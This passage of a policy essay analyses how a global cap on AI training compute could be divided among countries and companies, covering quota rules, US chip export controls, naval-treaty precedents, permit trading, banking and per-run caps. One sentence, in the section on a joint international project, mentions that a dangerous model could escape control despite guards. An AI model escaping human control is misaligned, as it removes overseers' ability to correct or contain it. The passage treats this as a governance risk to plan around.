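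Equal shares for the United States and China reflect their bargaining power, since either country could wreck the cap by staying out. In the table, the other countries together keep their current 18 units, and the United States and China get 41 each.

If 100 units equal 10²⁷ FLOP a year and one frontier run takes 10²⁶ FLOP, or ten units, then grandfathering would allow the United States seven runs a year and China one. Under the population rule, the United States couldn't complete one run a year. Norway, with about 0.07 per cent of the world's people, would get 7 × 10²³ FLOP, which is too little to be of much use unless it pooled its quota with other countries or sold it.

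The rest of the world has enough chips to use a larger quota. If it has 18 per cent of the 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted in January 2026, it could perform about 3.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year at 40 per cent utilisation. A quota of 57 units would use less than 2 per cent of that. These countries are limited mainly by a lack of companies that train frontier models. Poleg added up the training compute of the models in one of Epoch AI's databases and found that the United States and China account for nearly all frontier training compute. Quotas in proportion to past frontier training would therefore leave almost nothing for other countries.

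### Whose chips they are

If an American company owns a chip in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese developer, the chip counts as Malaysian by location, American by ownership, and Chinese by use.

Ownership is the most concentrated of the three. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. They have data centres in many countries, whose governments would probably claim at least part of the quota for the machines on their territory. Counting by use would favour China, whose companies rented the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s abroad in November 2026, by ChinaTalk's estimate.

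Smuggled chips complicate China's claim further. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves them out of its estimate for China. To get quota for them, the Chinese government would have to declare them, which would help American investigators find the smugglers. If it kept them secret, it would receive a smaller quota but have chips that inspectors didn't know about. The baseline count therefore tests China's honesty as well as helping to divide the cap, and it might be worth giving China a quota large enough to persuade it to disclose the chips.

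### Building before the count

A quota based on existing chips rewards countries for buying more before the chips are counted. If China doubled its computing power from 10 to 20 units while other countries added none, the world total would rise from 100 to 110 units and China's share from 10 to 18 per cent. If every country doubled its computing power, they would all have paid for twice as many chips without increasing their shares, and the compute overhang would be twice as large when the cap began.

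An extra unit of computing power raises a small holder's share of the total by more than a large holder's. If China has 10 of 100 units and adds one, its share rises from 10 per cent to 11/101, or 10.9 per cent, a gain of 0.9 percentage points. If the United States, with 72 units, adds one instead, its share rises from 72 per cent to 73/101, or 72.3 per cent, a gain of 0.3 points. The American gain is smaller because increasing the total dilutes a large existing share more than a small one.

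Oil exporters have faced the same temptation. In the mid-1980s, while OPEC members were debating whether to base quotas partly on reserves, Kuwait raised its reported reserves by about 40 per cent and the United Arab Emirates nearly tripled its own, without discoveries on that scale. Some of the older figures may have been too low, but many analysts suspect that the quotas were a motive. Governments would find it harder to report chips they don't have, because manufacturers keep sales records, but they could buy more chips to raise their quotas.

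A late base year makes this problem worse. If computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, about 70 per cent of it at the end of any year is less than a year old. If governments agreed on a cap in January and counted chips in December, most of what they counted would have arrived after the deal. The Kigali Amendment on refrigerants has a similar flaw for developing countries.

A retrospective base year removes the reward for buying after the announcement, but the parties would fight over which past year to use. According to Banyan Hill, the United States received 60 to 63 per cent of new computing power each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. The gap between the earliest and latest figures is larger than China's share. The United States would therefore want a recent base period, while the other countries together would get a larger share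 from an older one.

An old baseline can also give a country a surplus it did nothing to earn. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 measured countries' greenhouse gas emissions against 1990 levels. Russian industry had collapsed since 1990, so a target of staying at that year's level gave Russia a large surplus of emission rights. Under a compute cap, a country that abandoned its AI industry after the base year would receive a similar surplus.

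Population and GDP are harder to inflate than chip counts, since no government can double either in a year to enlarge its quota. If the parties insist on counting chips, they could count those each country held on the date talks were first announced, or average its holdings over several earlier years. But a government that expects talks can still buy chips early, and a plan to update the baseline later would again give countries a reason to buy chips for a larger quota.

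### Moving gradually from one rule to another

The usual compromise is to start with existing shares and move towards a different rule over a fixed period. In climate policy this is known as contraction and convergence, because total emissions shrink while national shares approach equality per person. If a country starts with share s₀ and should reach share s₁ after T years, its share in year t is

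share in year t = s₀ + (t/T) × (s₁ − s₀)

If the basis for dividing the cap shifts from existing computing power to GDP over ten years, the American share falls by 4.6 units a year, from 72 to 26. The rest of the world gains 3.9 units a year and China gains 0.7. The last row of the table shows the shares at the halfway point.

Whether the United States could accept this depends on how the total changes. If the cap falls just fast enough to hold effective compute constant, the American allowance after five years would be about a third smaller than at the start, and other countries' gains would all come out of it. If effective compute instead doubled each year, the total after five years would be 32 times its starting level. The American allowance would then be 32 × 49/72, or about 22 times its starting level, despite the smaller share. A looser cap is therefore easier to redistribute, although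 it does less to slow AI.

Shifting shares gradually also creates a commitment problem. The country losing share has a stronger reason to leave with each passing year, while the country gaining share must trust it to stay until the later, more valuable transfers. Separate timetables, like those in the Kigali Amendment for richer and poorer countries, could spread the cuts differently but wouldn't solve this problem.

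### American limits on chip exports

The closest any government has come to national compute quotas is a set of American rules on who may buy advanced chips. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which sorted countries into three tiers. In the top tier, the United States and 18 close partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy almost freely. In the bottom tier, about two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could expect to be refused.

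Each of the roughly 150 remaining countries got a basic allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the allocation came to about 50,000 H100s. India and Iceland got the same basic allocation, although India has almost 4,000 times as many people.

Under the framework, orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per company didn't count towards the national allocation. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could get its allocation doubled. An approved company could buy up to 320,000 H100-equivalents for a country. American cloud providers with a global authorisation had to keep at least half their AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country.

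Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the framework, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). It remained in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months.

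In March 2026, American officials considered a replacement that would have set conditions by the size of an installation. Reuters saw a draft, which The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports* describes:

- Even an installation of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a licence. To qualify for an exemption, the exporter would have to monitor the chips and the buyer would have to use software that stopped them from joining a larger cluster.
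- A foreign company that wanted up to 100,000 chips would need assurances from its government to the American one.
- For up to 200,000 chips, American export officials might also visit the site.
- For 200,000 or more, the buyer's country might have to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees.

Saif Khan, a former Biden official, thought the draft could help stop smuggling, but he worried that worldwide licensing would serve as leverage over allies rather than as a security measure. The administration dropped the plan a little over a week later because the American AI industry opposed it, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*.

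The current rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, formally rescinds the Diffusion Framework, including its country tiers, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) confirms. Besides the limit on data centres that serve Chinese companies, it requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that report their shipments. Shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless only preapproved parties take part, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Officials are taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the details. As of early December 2026, the United States has licence requirements for many countries but no general table of national chip allocations.

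President Trump went further on 20 November, saying he would forbid American companies to build data centres abroad, although he admitted he hadn't yet discussed the idea with his advisers, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*. If a future cap counted chips by location, such a ban would also raise the American quota.

US export rules set one numerical limit on chip sales to China. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences for the Nvidia H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at 50 per cent of shipments of that product to customers in the United States. If sellers have shipped 900,000 units of a chip to American customers, for example, they may ship at most 450,000 to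 China and Macau, a third of the combined total. The Bureau says its conditions are meant to ensure that a buyer country's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". The ratio doesn't count American purchases of newer chips, so it doesn't limit the overall computing gap between the countries.

Each licensed buyer also has an allowance, apparently up to 100,000 H200s, most of which must stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). In practice, Beijing seems to have restricted the trade more than Washington did. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each (Financial Express, 2026, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*). Nvidia said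 on 17 November that it was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, and gave no reason.

All of these rules are limits one supplier sets for its customers. They don't cap American training, the countries on the list didn't agree to them, and a customer can escape them by finding another supplier or making its own chips. They do show that officials can write quotas in terms of computing power and attach conditions to each level. But the two broadest schemes failed before they took effect, under pressure from American industry and friendly governments, and a shared cap would also restrict American companies at home.

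### The naval ratios of 1922

Rivals have accepted fixed and unequal quotas before. In the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), then the measure of a navy's strength. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy got 175,000 each. The treaty combined these national quotas with a limit of 35,000 tons on each new capital ship, much as a compute agreement might combine an aggregate cap with a per-run cap.

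The American plan took existing fleets as its starting point and included ships under construction, which led to a dispute over the base date. Japan had put the battleship *Mutsu* into commission in October 1921, weeks before the conference opened. The Americans wanted it scrapped as unfinished, but Japan refused. In the compromise, Japan kept the *Mutsu*, the United States completed two more battleships, and Britain built two new ones.

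Japan had asked for 70 per cent of the American tonnage and accepted 60. American codebreakers were reading its telegrams and knew that its government would settle for the lower figure. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. In an unlimited race, the United States, with its much larger economy, could have outbuilt Japan by more than 5 to 3.

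The Washington Naval Treaty stopped the battleship race, but navies shifted their effort to ships whose numbers it didn't limit. It allowed cruisers of up to 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, and the main navies built them right up to the permitted size. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to agree on cruiser numbers, and it took until the London Naval Treaty of 1930 to cap the totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Under a cap on training compute, developers could similarly shift to uses of compute that the cap doesn't cover.

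Many Japanese naval officers never accepted the lower ratio, which they thought dangerous and humiliating. The London treaty gave Japan about 70 per cent of the American tonnage in light cruisers and destroyers and equality in submarines, but opposition grew. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. It demanded equal limits at the next conference, walked out in January 1936 when the others refused, and left the treaty at the end of that year. The unequal ratio had held for well over a decade, which would be a long time in AI. But Japan left over a quota of 60 per cent of America's, and grandfathering would give China only 14 per cent.

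### China and permanent second place

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. It concludes that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling", a form of trade pressure, to bring about a mutual deal. The first claim is about the terms China would accept, and the second is about how to make it prefer those terms to no agreement.

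The first claim is plausible because China has some chance of catching up without a deal. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's present share of AI computing at about 11 per cent, measured by electrical power, and assumes that it will reach about 15 per cent by 2031. A permanent quota of 10 units would be worse for China than that forecast. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* notes that China is also adding electricity generation much faster than the United States. A cap would therefore take effect just as China's advantages began to count.

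The Chinese government has other reasons for suspicion. In his September essay, Amodei proposed a slower pace along with tighter export controls to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible", and the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the essay as fearmongering. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing how long the United States and the Soviet Union had taken to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union".

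Trade pressure could persuade a country to accept a quota by making it worse off without a deal. Suppose China expects its position without an agreement to be worth 15 units, so it refuses a quota of 10. If trade restrictions would reduce that value to 8, China does better to accept. But China gains nothing by agreeing unless the United States would then lift the restrictions or never impose them.

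China also has ways to resist. It depends less on the American market than it used to and has shown it will withhold critical minerals and magnets, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures after the November rule. In the example, retaliation would lower the value of no deal for both sides, and the United States might be the one to give way.

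A threat to withhold chips is also weaker against a government that is already turning chips away. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* argues that the American controls of October 2022 greatly sped up China's push for self-reliance. Each new restriction may therefore reduce the leverage for the next one. Still, Chinese companies rent a lot of foreign computing power, and Bessent, the US treasury secretary, thinks China's chip industry is "probably many years behind", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The leverage is probably real for now, but it won't last indefinitely.

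The harder obstacle may be in Washington. Bessent has also said that American laboratories need to keep their technological lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. An American government that believes this will not offer 41 units each. A division of computing power would also need exact figures in writing, and according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, even the agreement that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on human control of military AI does not appear in any written statement from the talks.

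The word "permanently" leaves some room for compromise between these positions. A ten-year move to parity would transfer 3.1 units a year from the United States to China, so China would be in second place only temporarily. The parties could also agree to a per-run cap, which would give China formal parity in the largest models while the United States kept more compute for everything else. China might regard that as too little, since the additional chips would let the United States run more experiments and more copies of each finished model.

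### Countries with little compute

Most countries have no frontier developer and no large stock of chips. Past training by richer countries is a weak argument for giving these countries larger quotas, because a model that Americans trained in 2026 uses up nothing that Kenya would need in 2036. In climate talks, by contrast, poorer countries argue that richer ones have already used up much of the atmosphere's capacity to absorb carbon dioxide.

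A cap gives these countries a different claim. Without a cap, a country that enters late can buy chips and start training. Once governments have divided the permitted total, a newcomer needs a share that another country already holds. A rule based on existing use would therefore keep countries out of frontier training even though they had no part in creating the danger and would bear the consequences if the cap failed.

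These countries also have little say in the negotiations. The Brussels Times article criticizes the talks between Washington and Beijing for leaving out the rest of the world, including Europe. China has promoted a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, founded on 29 July. It could give countries outside the American alliance a place to press for shares, although China would have its own reasons to support them.

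Negotiators could set aside part of the cap for newcomers. In the example of 10²⁷ FLOP a year, a reserve of ten units would allow one frontier run a year, which a group of countries could share. Many governments might prefer cheap access to finished models, since they can run a model in hospitals or schools without being able to train one. The Miotti–Wasil treaty takes this approach. Its parties would cooperate so that the benefits of safe AI reach all countries, but the treaty guarantees no country a particular amount. Countries with this kind of access depend on a supplier that can withdraw it, and many already have that complaint about American chip rules.

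The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* opens with an outline of Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and developers make all AI research public, allowing dozens of companies around the world to catch up with the leaders. The outline includes no national shares. Public research would remove one advantage of the leading companies, but companies elsewhere would still need chips, and in Plan A permits to produce more hardware go to the highest bidder. Poor countries would get some of the permit revenue only if the deal shared it across borders.

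### An exemption for a joint project

Another way to avoid dividing frontier AI development among countries is to have them do it jointly. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. The consortium would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would share the benefits. Everyone else would have to stay below the cap. The treaty that Miotti drafted with Wasil does not include this exemption for a consortium.

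A joint project could make unequal quotas easier to accept. If the parties reserved 20 of the 100 units for it and divided the other 80 in proportion to existing computing power, the United States would have 57.6, China 8 and the rest of the world 14.4. China's own quota would be smaller than before, but it could have an equal voice in the only project allowed to train the largest models. With no rival at the frontier, the project's members could stop for safety tests without falling behind.

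Critics of exempting a joint international project object that a dangerous model is dangerous whoever trains it. Calling the project international and putting guards around it would not prevent the model from escaping control. The exemption also makes the cap harder to explain and defend. If governments set the cap low enough to be confident that a somewhat larger run would be safe, countries will ask for exemptions for their own important work. If they set it near the point of real danger, the joint project cannot safely exceed it either.

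Supporters can answer that risk depends partly on how people train a model. A single project with good security, a large safety staff and no competitors may be safer than several companies in a hurry. That answer is strongest if careful work can make a large model safe, and fails if nobody yet knows how to control one. Scher and colleagues allow for a joint project only after researchers have solved the main technical problems. This avoids the objection but gives China nothing in the meantime.

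The members would also have to decide who hosts the computers, who may copy the models and how many votes each country has. ITER, the international fusion experiment in France, gives every member the right to all the resulting know-how, although the European Union pays about 45 per cent of the construction costs and each of the other six members about 9. Sharing a powerful AI model is riskier, because each copy is another chance for thieves to steal it or for a government to misuse it.

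Votes in a joint AI project may be as hard to divide as compute. China produces about 17 per cent of the world's output at market exchange rates but has only about 6 per cent of the votes in the International Monetary Fund. The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes and can block any change in voting shares alone, because a change needs an 85 per cent majority. If the founding members of a joint AI project based their votes on the chips they owned in 2026, China would want a date and a formula for revising those votes to be set before it joined.

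## Dividing a national quota among companies

A government with a national quota must decide which companies may use it. Suppose the quota is 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the year, split into 40 permits of 10²⁵ FLOP each. Last year company A used 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for frontier training and company B used 2 × 10²⁶. Company C has the money and staff to train a frontier model but has never done so.

### Four ways to hand out the permits

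| Method | Who gains | New entrants | What companies gain by doing beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, by past use | The largest past users | Have to buy from incumbents | Training more in the baseline period |
| Free, by efficiency benchmark | Developers that get many models out of their compute | Get nothing until they have models to count, unless the government sets some permits aside | Improving their methods, or inflating the count of models |
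| Auction | The public, through the revenue | Can bid, but need cash up front | Raising money, or agreeing with rivals to bid low |
| Case-by-case licence | Whoever convinces the regulator | Depend on the regulator and must pay for an application | Safety work that the regulator can see, and lobbying |

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi write the rule for past use as

Aᵢ = γ × Hᵢ

where Hᵢ is company i's use in a baseline period and γ is a fraction that falls over time. With γ = 0.5, A gets 30 permits, B gets 10 and C gets none. If permits sell for $35 million each, A has received an asset worth $1.05 billion.

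The usual reason for giving permits away is that companies that have to pay for them may move abroad. Bornstein and Bedi expect this to happen in AI. The threat is weaker if other countries have joined the cap, since a company that moved to one of them would need part of that country's quota.

If the regulator keeps updating the baseline, companies will also use permits just to keep them, for example by doing training runs they don't need. Airlines did something similar in early 2020, when they flew nearly empty planes because they would lose airport slots that they used less than 80 per cent of the time. Regulators then suspended the rule.

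An efficiency benchmark bases permits on what a company produced. If A trained three models at 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP each and B trained two equally capable ones at 10²⁶ each, a benchmark of 10²⁶ FLOP per model qualifies A for 30 permits and B for 20. The government has only 40, so it cuts both by a fifth, to 24 and 16. B does better than under the past-use rule, which gave it fewer permits because it had used less compute.

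Rewarding efficiency makes less sense under a training cap than it does for steel or cement, because better training methods are the reason the cap has to fall every year. Models are also harder to count than tonnes of steel, and a company could claim that three variants of one model are three products.

An auction doesn't reward past training, and company C can bid on the same terms as company A. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, would auction tradable permits for hardware and robots. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review, says that under the plan hardware and robot production may grow fourfold a year, the United States has a cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents and 80 million robots in 2032, and a robot permit costs about $200,000. The reviewer would expect a higher price. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* says that a permit is harder to evade than an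 ordinary tax on capital because companies pay before they build. But these permits cover hardware production, so a buyer could still use all its chips for one enormous training run.

Under case-by-case licensing, the regulator judges each training run separately. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would authorise only developers that submit to oversight to train potentially risky frontier systems. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) agrees with Heim and Koessler that compute alone shouldn't settle such decisions. Licensing therefore lets the regulator make a better decision than it could by counting operations, if it knows enough about the system, but it may not before training. *Certified Safe* (2024), which sketches an approval system for frontier AI, warns that new abilities can appear suddenly and unpredictably. The regulator could license a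 run in stages and test the partly trained model before each stage.

Choosing among applicants is also slow. American regulators first awarded mobile-phone licences through comparative hearings, then by lottery, until Congress authorised auctions in 1993.

### Why companies would trade

Trading permits lowers the cost of a cap when some companies lose more profit than others from the same cut in training. Suppose the government issues permits based on past use, so that company A has to give up 30 permits' worth of training and company B has to give up 10. Giving up one permit's worth costs A $50 million in lost profit and B $20 million. Without trade, A loses 30 × $50 million = $1,500 million and B loses 10 × $20 million = $200 million, for a total of $1,700 million.

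If A buys B's ten permits at $35 million each, each company gives up 20 permits' worth of training. Their combined loss is 20 × 50 + 20 × 20 = $1,400 million, $300 million less than without the trade. A has paid $350 million to avoid losing $500 million, and B has received $350 million for permits worth $200 million to it. The total compute is still 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

If trading had no transaction costs, A would end up with these permits no matter who received them first. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) argues that transaction costs in AI are substantial, so the initial allocation of access to compute affects efficiency as well as fairness. It also predicts that markets will favour uses whose value buyers know in advance, such as routine commercial services, over exploratory research. A permit market could likewise favour another commercial model over a safety experiment, because the experiment earns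 its owner little.

Google's teams already trade compute quotas in an internal market. According to *Quota Marketplace* (2026), the market allocates several hundred thousand AI chips for training, a double-digit percentage of the company's total. So trading quotas at scale is technically possible. But Google can step in if one of its teams hoards chips, while competing AI companies have no shared owner that could do the same.

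### Buying permits to keep a rival out

A market in frontier training permits would have only a handful of buyers, compared with the roughly 10,000 power stations and factories in the European Union's carbon market. Only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. With perhaps a dozen purchases a year, the permits would have no reliable market price, and one company could buy enough of them to shut out the others.

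A firm that has the market to itself might be willing to pay more for permits than its potential competitors would. Suppose firm A is alone in the market and firm B needs one more permit to compete. In the earlier two-firm example, each competing firm earned 900, while a firm with the market to itself would earn 2,025. The permit is therefore worth at most 900 to B, but A loses 2,025 − 900 = 1,125 if B gets it. A will outbid B, even if it never uses the permit. The economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made the same argument about patents in 1982.

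An unused permit does no harm to safety, and it even reduces total training. But it leaves customers paying a monopoly price and weakens public support for a cap that protects one company.

Governments have used rules in other auctions to keep a few companies from buying everything. In 2000, Britain reserved the largest of its five third-generation mobile licences for a newcomer, so the four existing operators couldn't buy them all. California's carbon market limits how many permits one company may buy at an auction and how many it may hold. A compute regulator could adopt both kinds of rule, but if there are only five bidders, each must be allowed to buy at least a fifth of the permits for all of them to be sold.

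### Trading the same total into one larger run

How a national quota is divided among companies can affect risk even if the total stays the same, because one large training run can produce a more dangerous model than many small ones. In this respect, training compute is more like pollutants that do their damage locally than like carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so it makes no difference which power station emits a tonne, but trading can concentrate local pollutants in one neighbourhood without changing the total.

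Suppose the government gives its 40 permits to eight companies, five each, and one company then buys all of them.

| | Total training (FLOP) | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Before trading | 4 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| After one company buys all 40 permits | 4 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| After the same purchase, with a per-run cap of 5 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁵ |

If a buyer uses 40 permits for a single run, every permit is valid and the country stays within its quota, but the largest run becomes eight times as big. If better training methods triple effective compute each year, developers would need almost two years to get the same increase from methods alone. Regulators that allow trading should therefore add a per-run cap, such as the one in Miotti and Wasil's draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. With a cap of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the buyer could do eight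 runs of that size but could not combine them into one.

The per-run cap reduces the gains from trading permits. If A valued B's permits at $50 million each only because they would allow a record-breaking run, A will offer less for them once that run is illegal. A loses that gain, but it would have come from the kind of dangerous run the cap is meant to prevent.

### Saving permits for later

Carbon markets usually let companies save, or "bank", unused permits for later years. Banking steadies the permit price and lets companies profit from cutting emissions early. Companies with saved permits also have a reason to support a strict cap in future, because it would make those permits more valuable.

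Banking is much more dangerous under a training cap, because a saved permit can be used to train a more capable model as methods improve. Suppose a company gets ten permits, or 10²⁶ FLOP, in the first year. Methods become three times as efficient each year, so its allocation falls to a third each year to compensate, giving it 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the second year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ in the third. If it saves everything, it can do a run of 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the third year. Each operation then achieves as much as nine did in the first year, so the run is equivalent to 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP with first-year methods, 13 times the level the falling cap was meant to maintain.

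The company wouldn't need to save any chips to do this. It could have used them to serve customers in the meantime.

The regulator could divide the value of saved permits by three each year. In the example, this would reduce the final run to 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is still three years' allowance.

If every permit expires after a year, no company can save up several years' worth. But expiry also makes prices less stable. In the Los Angeles market for nitrogen oxide permits, where companies couldn't bank them, the average price rose roughly tenfold in 2000 as power stations increased output during California's electricity crisis. Expiry also discourages developers from postponing a training run for more safety tests, because they may lose the right to do it. Regulators could give developers that pause for such tests a few months' extension. An expiry date doesn't prevent a company from buying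 all 40 permits in the same year.

A holding limit restricts how many permits a company may have at one time. If the limit is ten, no company can corner a market of 40 permits or store them up for years. But a company could buy ten, use them, then buy ten more and continue training the same model. To prevent that, the regulator would have to count the permits already used on the model, which amounts to a per-run cap. It would also have to count permits held by subsidiaries and partners as the company's own.

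Limits on how many permits a company can hold are the better remedy for hoarding, and expiry dates are the better remedy for permits left over from years when the cap was looser. Only a cap on each training run reliably limits how large a run can be.

### Permits weighted by risk

In February 2026, Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, proposed a permit system in which a developer that evaluators judge safer would need fewer permits for the same training run. Safety work would therefore save the developer money, and the market would allocate the compute.

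Christoph would enforce the scheme through random audits and escalating penalties rather than by monitoring every run. This works only if the expected penalty is higher than the saving from cheating. If a company saves $350 million by not buying ten permits at $35 million each, and has a one-in-five chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed $1,750 million (350 / 0.2). Revenue from permit auctions would fund audits, evaluation and public safety research in countries that lack them, and groups of countries could recognise one another's audits.

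With this weighting, the cap no longer fixes the total amount of training compute. If A has a multiplier of 0.5, its 30 permits allow 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 3 × 10²⁶. If every developer earns that multiplier, the total allowed doubles without any new permits. The regulator could issue fewer permits as the average multiplier falls, but a careful developer would then get less reward for its work.

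Christoph compares the scheme to bank regulation, in which riskier assets require more capital. Banks have an incentive to rate their assets as safe, and under international rules agreed in 2017, a bank's own risk models cannot lower its risk-weighted total below 72.5 per cent of the standard calculation. Compute permits would need a similar minimum multiplier, especially if developers choose and pay their own evaluators.

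A multiplier based on safeguards also doesn't address concentration, though it could if it rose with the size of the run. Suppose a run needs one permit for each 10²⁵ FLOP up to 5 × 10²⁵, and four permits for each 10²⁵ beyond that. A company with all 40 permits would use five for the first 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the other 35 would cover only another 8.75 × 10²⁵. Its largest run would be about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, down from 4 × 10²⁶. This might suit a government that is unsure where to set an absolute limit, but a company that gathered more permits could still do a larger run.

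Christoph acknowledges that regulators would have difficulty defining high-stakes runs, stopping developers from splitting work to stay below the threshold, and preventing the monitoring from turning into government surveillance of private innovation.

### A market that leaves training free

Bornstein and Bedi published their cap-and-trade model in January 2026 and revised it in May. The regulator gives each company free allowances, measured in units of electrical power:

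Aᵢ = Oᵢ × B × Cᵢ

where:

- Aᵢ is the number of allowances company i receives;
- Oᵢ is its output, measured as the number of operations it performs;
- B is the benchmark, the power an efficient company needs per operation;
- Cᵢ is an assistance factor, normally 1, which the regulator can raise or lower, for example to penalise past violations.

A company with Aᵢ allowances that actually needs power Eᵢ per operation can perform Fᵢ = Aᵢ / Eᵢ operations. For example, a company with an output of 100, a benchmark of 1 and an assistance factor of 1 gets 100 allowances. If it needs only 0.8 units of power per operation, it can perform 125 operations, or perform 100 and sell the remaining 20 allowances.

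The formula doesn't fix a total, because a company that performs more operations qualifies for more allowances the next time the regulator measures its output. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall each year and reduce the total number of operations. But if companies' own power needs fall at the same rate, B / Eᵢ stays the same, and the number of operations doesn't fall. The rule reduces the electricity used per operation, but it wouldn't limit total computation.

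For the market itself, they assume that a company wants to minimise the sum of its model's error and its computing costs. With x operations, the error is x⁻ᵏ, where k describes how quickly it falls, and each operation costs a. The company's best choice is

x* = (k / a)^(1/(k+1))

If it can buy or sell permission for an operation at price b, each operation also costs it b, either as a payment or as a lost sale. Its best choice becomes

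x* = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

A company uses less compute whenever b is positive. With k = 1, a = 0.01 and b = 0.03, its use falls from 10 operations to 5. A company with permission for 10 sells the 5 it doesn't use and ends up better off than without the scheme, while one with permission for only 5 has nothing to sell and ends up worse off.

The number of permits doesn't appear in the formula for x*. Bornstein and Bedi assume a price, so their result shows that a positive price reduces computing, as would a tax of the same size. In a real market, the price depends on how many permits there are. If two identical companies each had permits for 10 operations and wanted to use only 5 at the assumed price, both would try to sell and nobody would buy. The price would drop to zero, and both would go back to using 10.

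The model covers a single year and leaves out permit banking, although the proposed scheme allows it. It also leaves out rivalry, so a company never buys permits to keep them from a competitor. These simplifications are reasonable for thousands of small users but not for five frontier developers.

Bornstein and Bedi apply the cap only to inference for consumers. They think a cap on development would be unrealistic and hurt research, and point out that inference brings in most of the revenue and accounts for an outsized share of AI's emissions. A cap meant to address dangerous models should do nearly the opposite. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, customers and other uses. If Anthropic had to halve a customer share of 27 per cent, it could move 13.5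 percentage points to research and other uses, raising their combined share from 73 to 86.5 per cent.

This shift has limits. Gan notes that Anthropic also warns it may hold infrastructure poorly suited to its needs if those needs change. Customers pay for much of the research, so a strict inference cap would eventually leave less money for training.

### What happened in the European carbon market

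Each allowance in the EU Emissions Trading System gives its holder the right to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide. In the trial period from 2005 to 2007, governments gave away too many allowances and sold very few. When companies reported in spring 2006 that they had emitted less than their allowances permitted, the price of an allowance fell within days from about €30 to roughly half that. It was close to zero by the end of 2007, because companies couldn't carry unused allowances into the next period.

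Power companies profited from free emissions allowances by raising electricity prices as if they had bought them, since using an allowance meant giving up the chance to sell it. AI developers with free permits could raise their prices in the same way. From 2013 the EU made most power stations buy allowances at auction, but it kept giving many factories free ones so that they wouldn't move abroad. Free allocation is evidently hard to end. The European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026) counts 9.23 billion free allowances between 2013 and 2025 and 8.78 billion auctioned ones.

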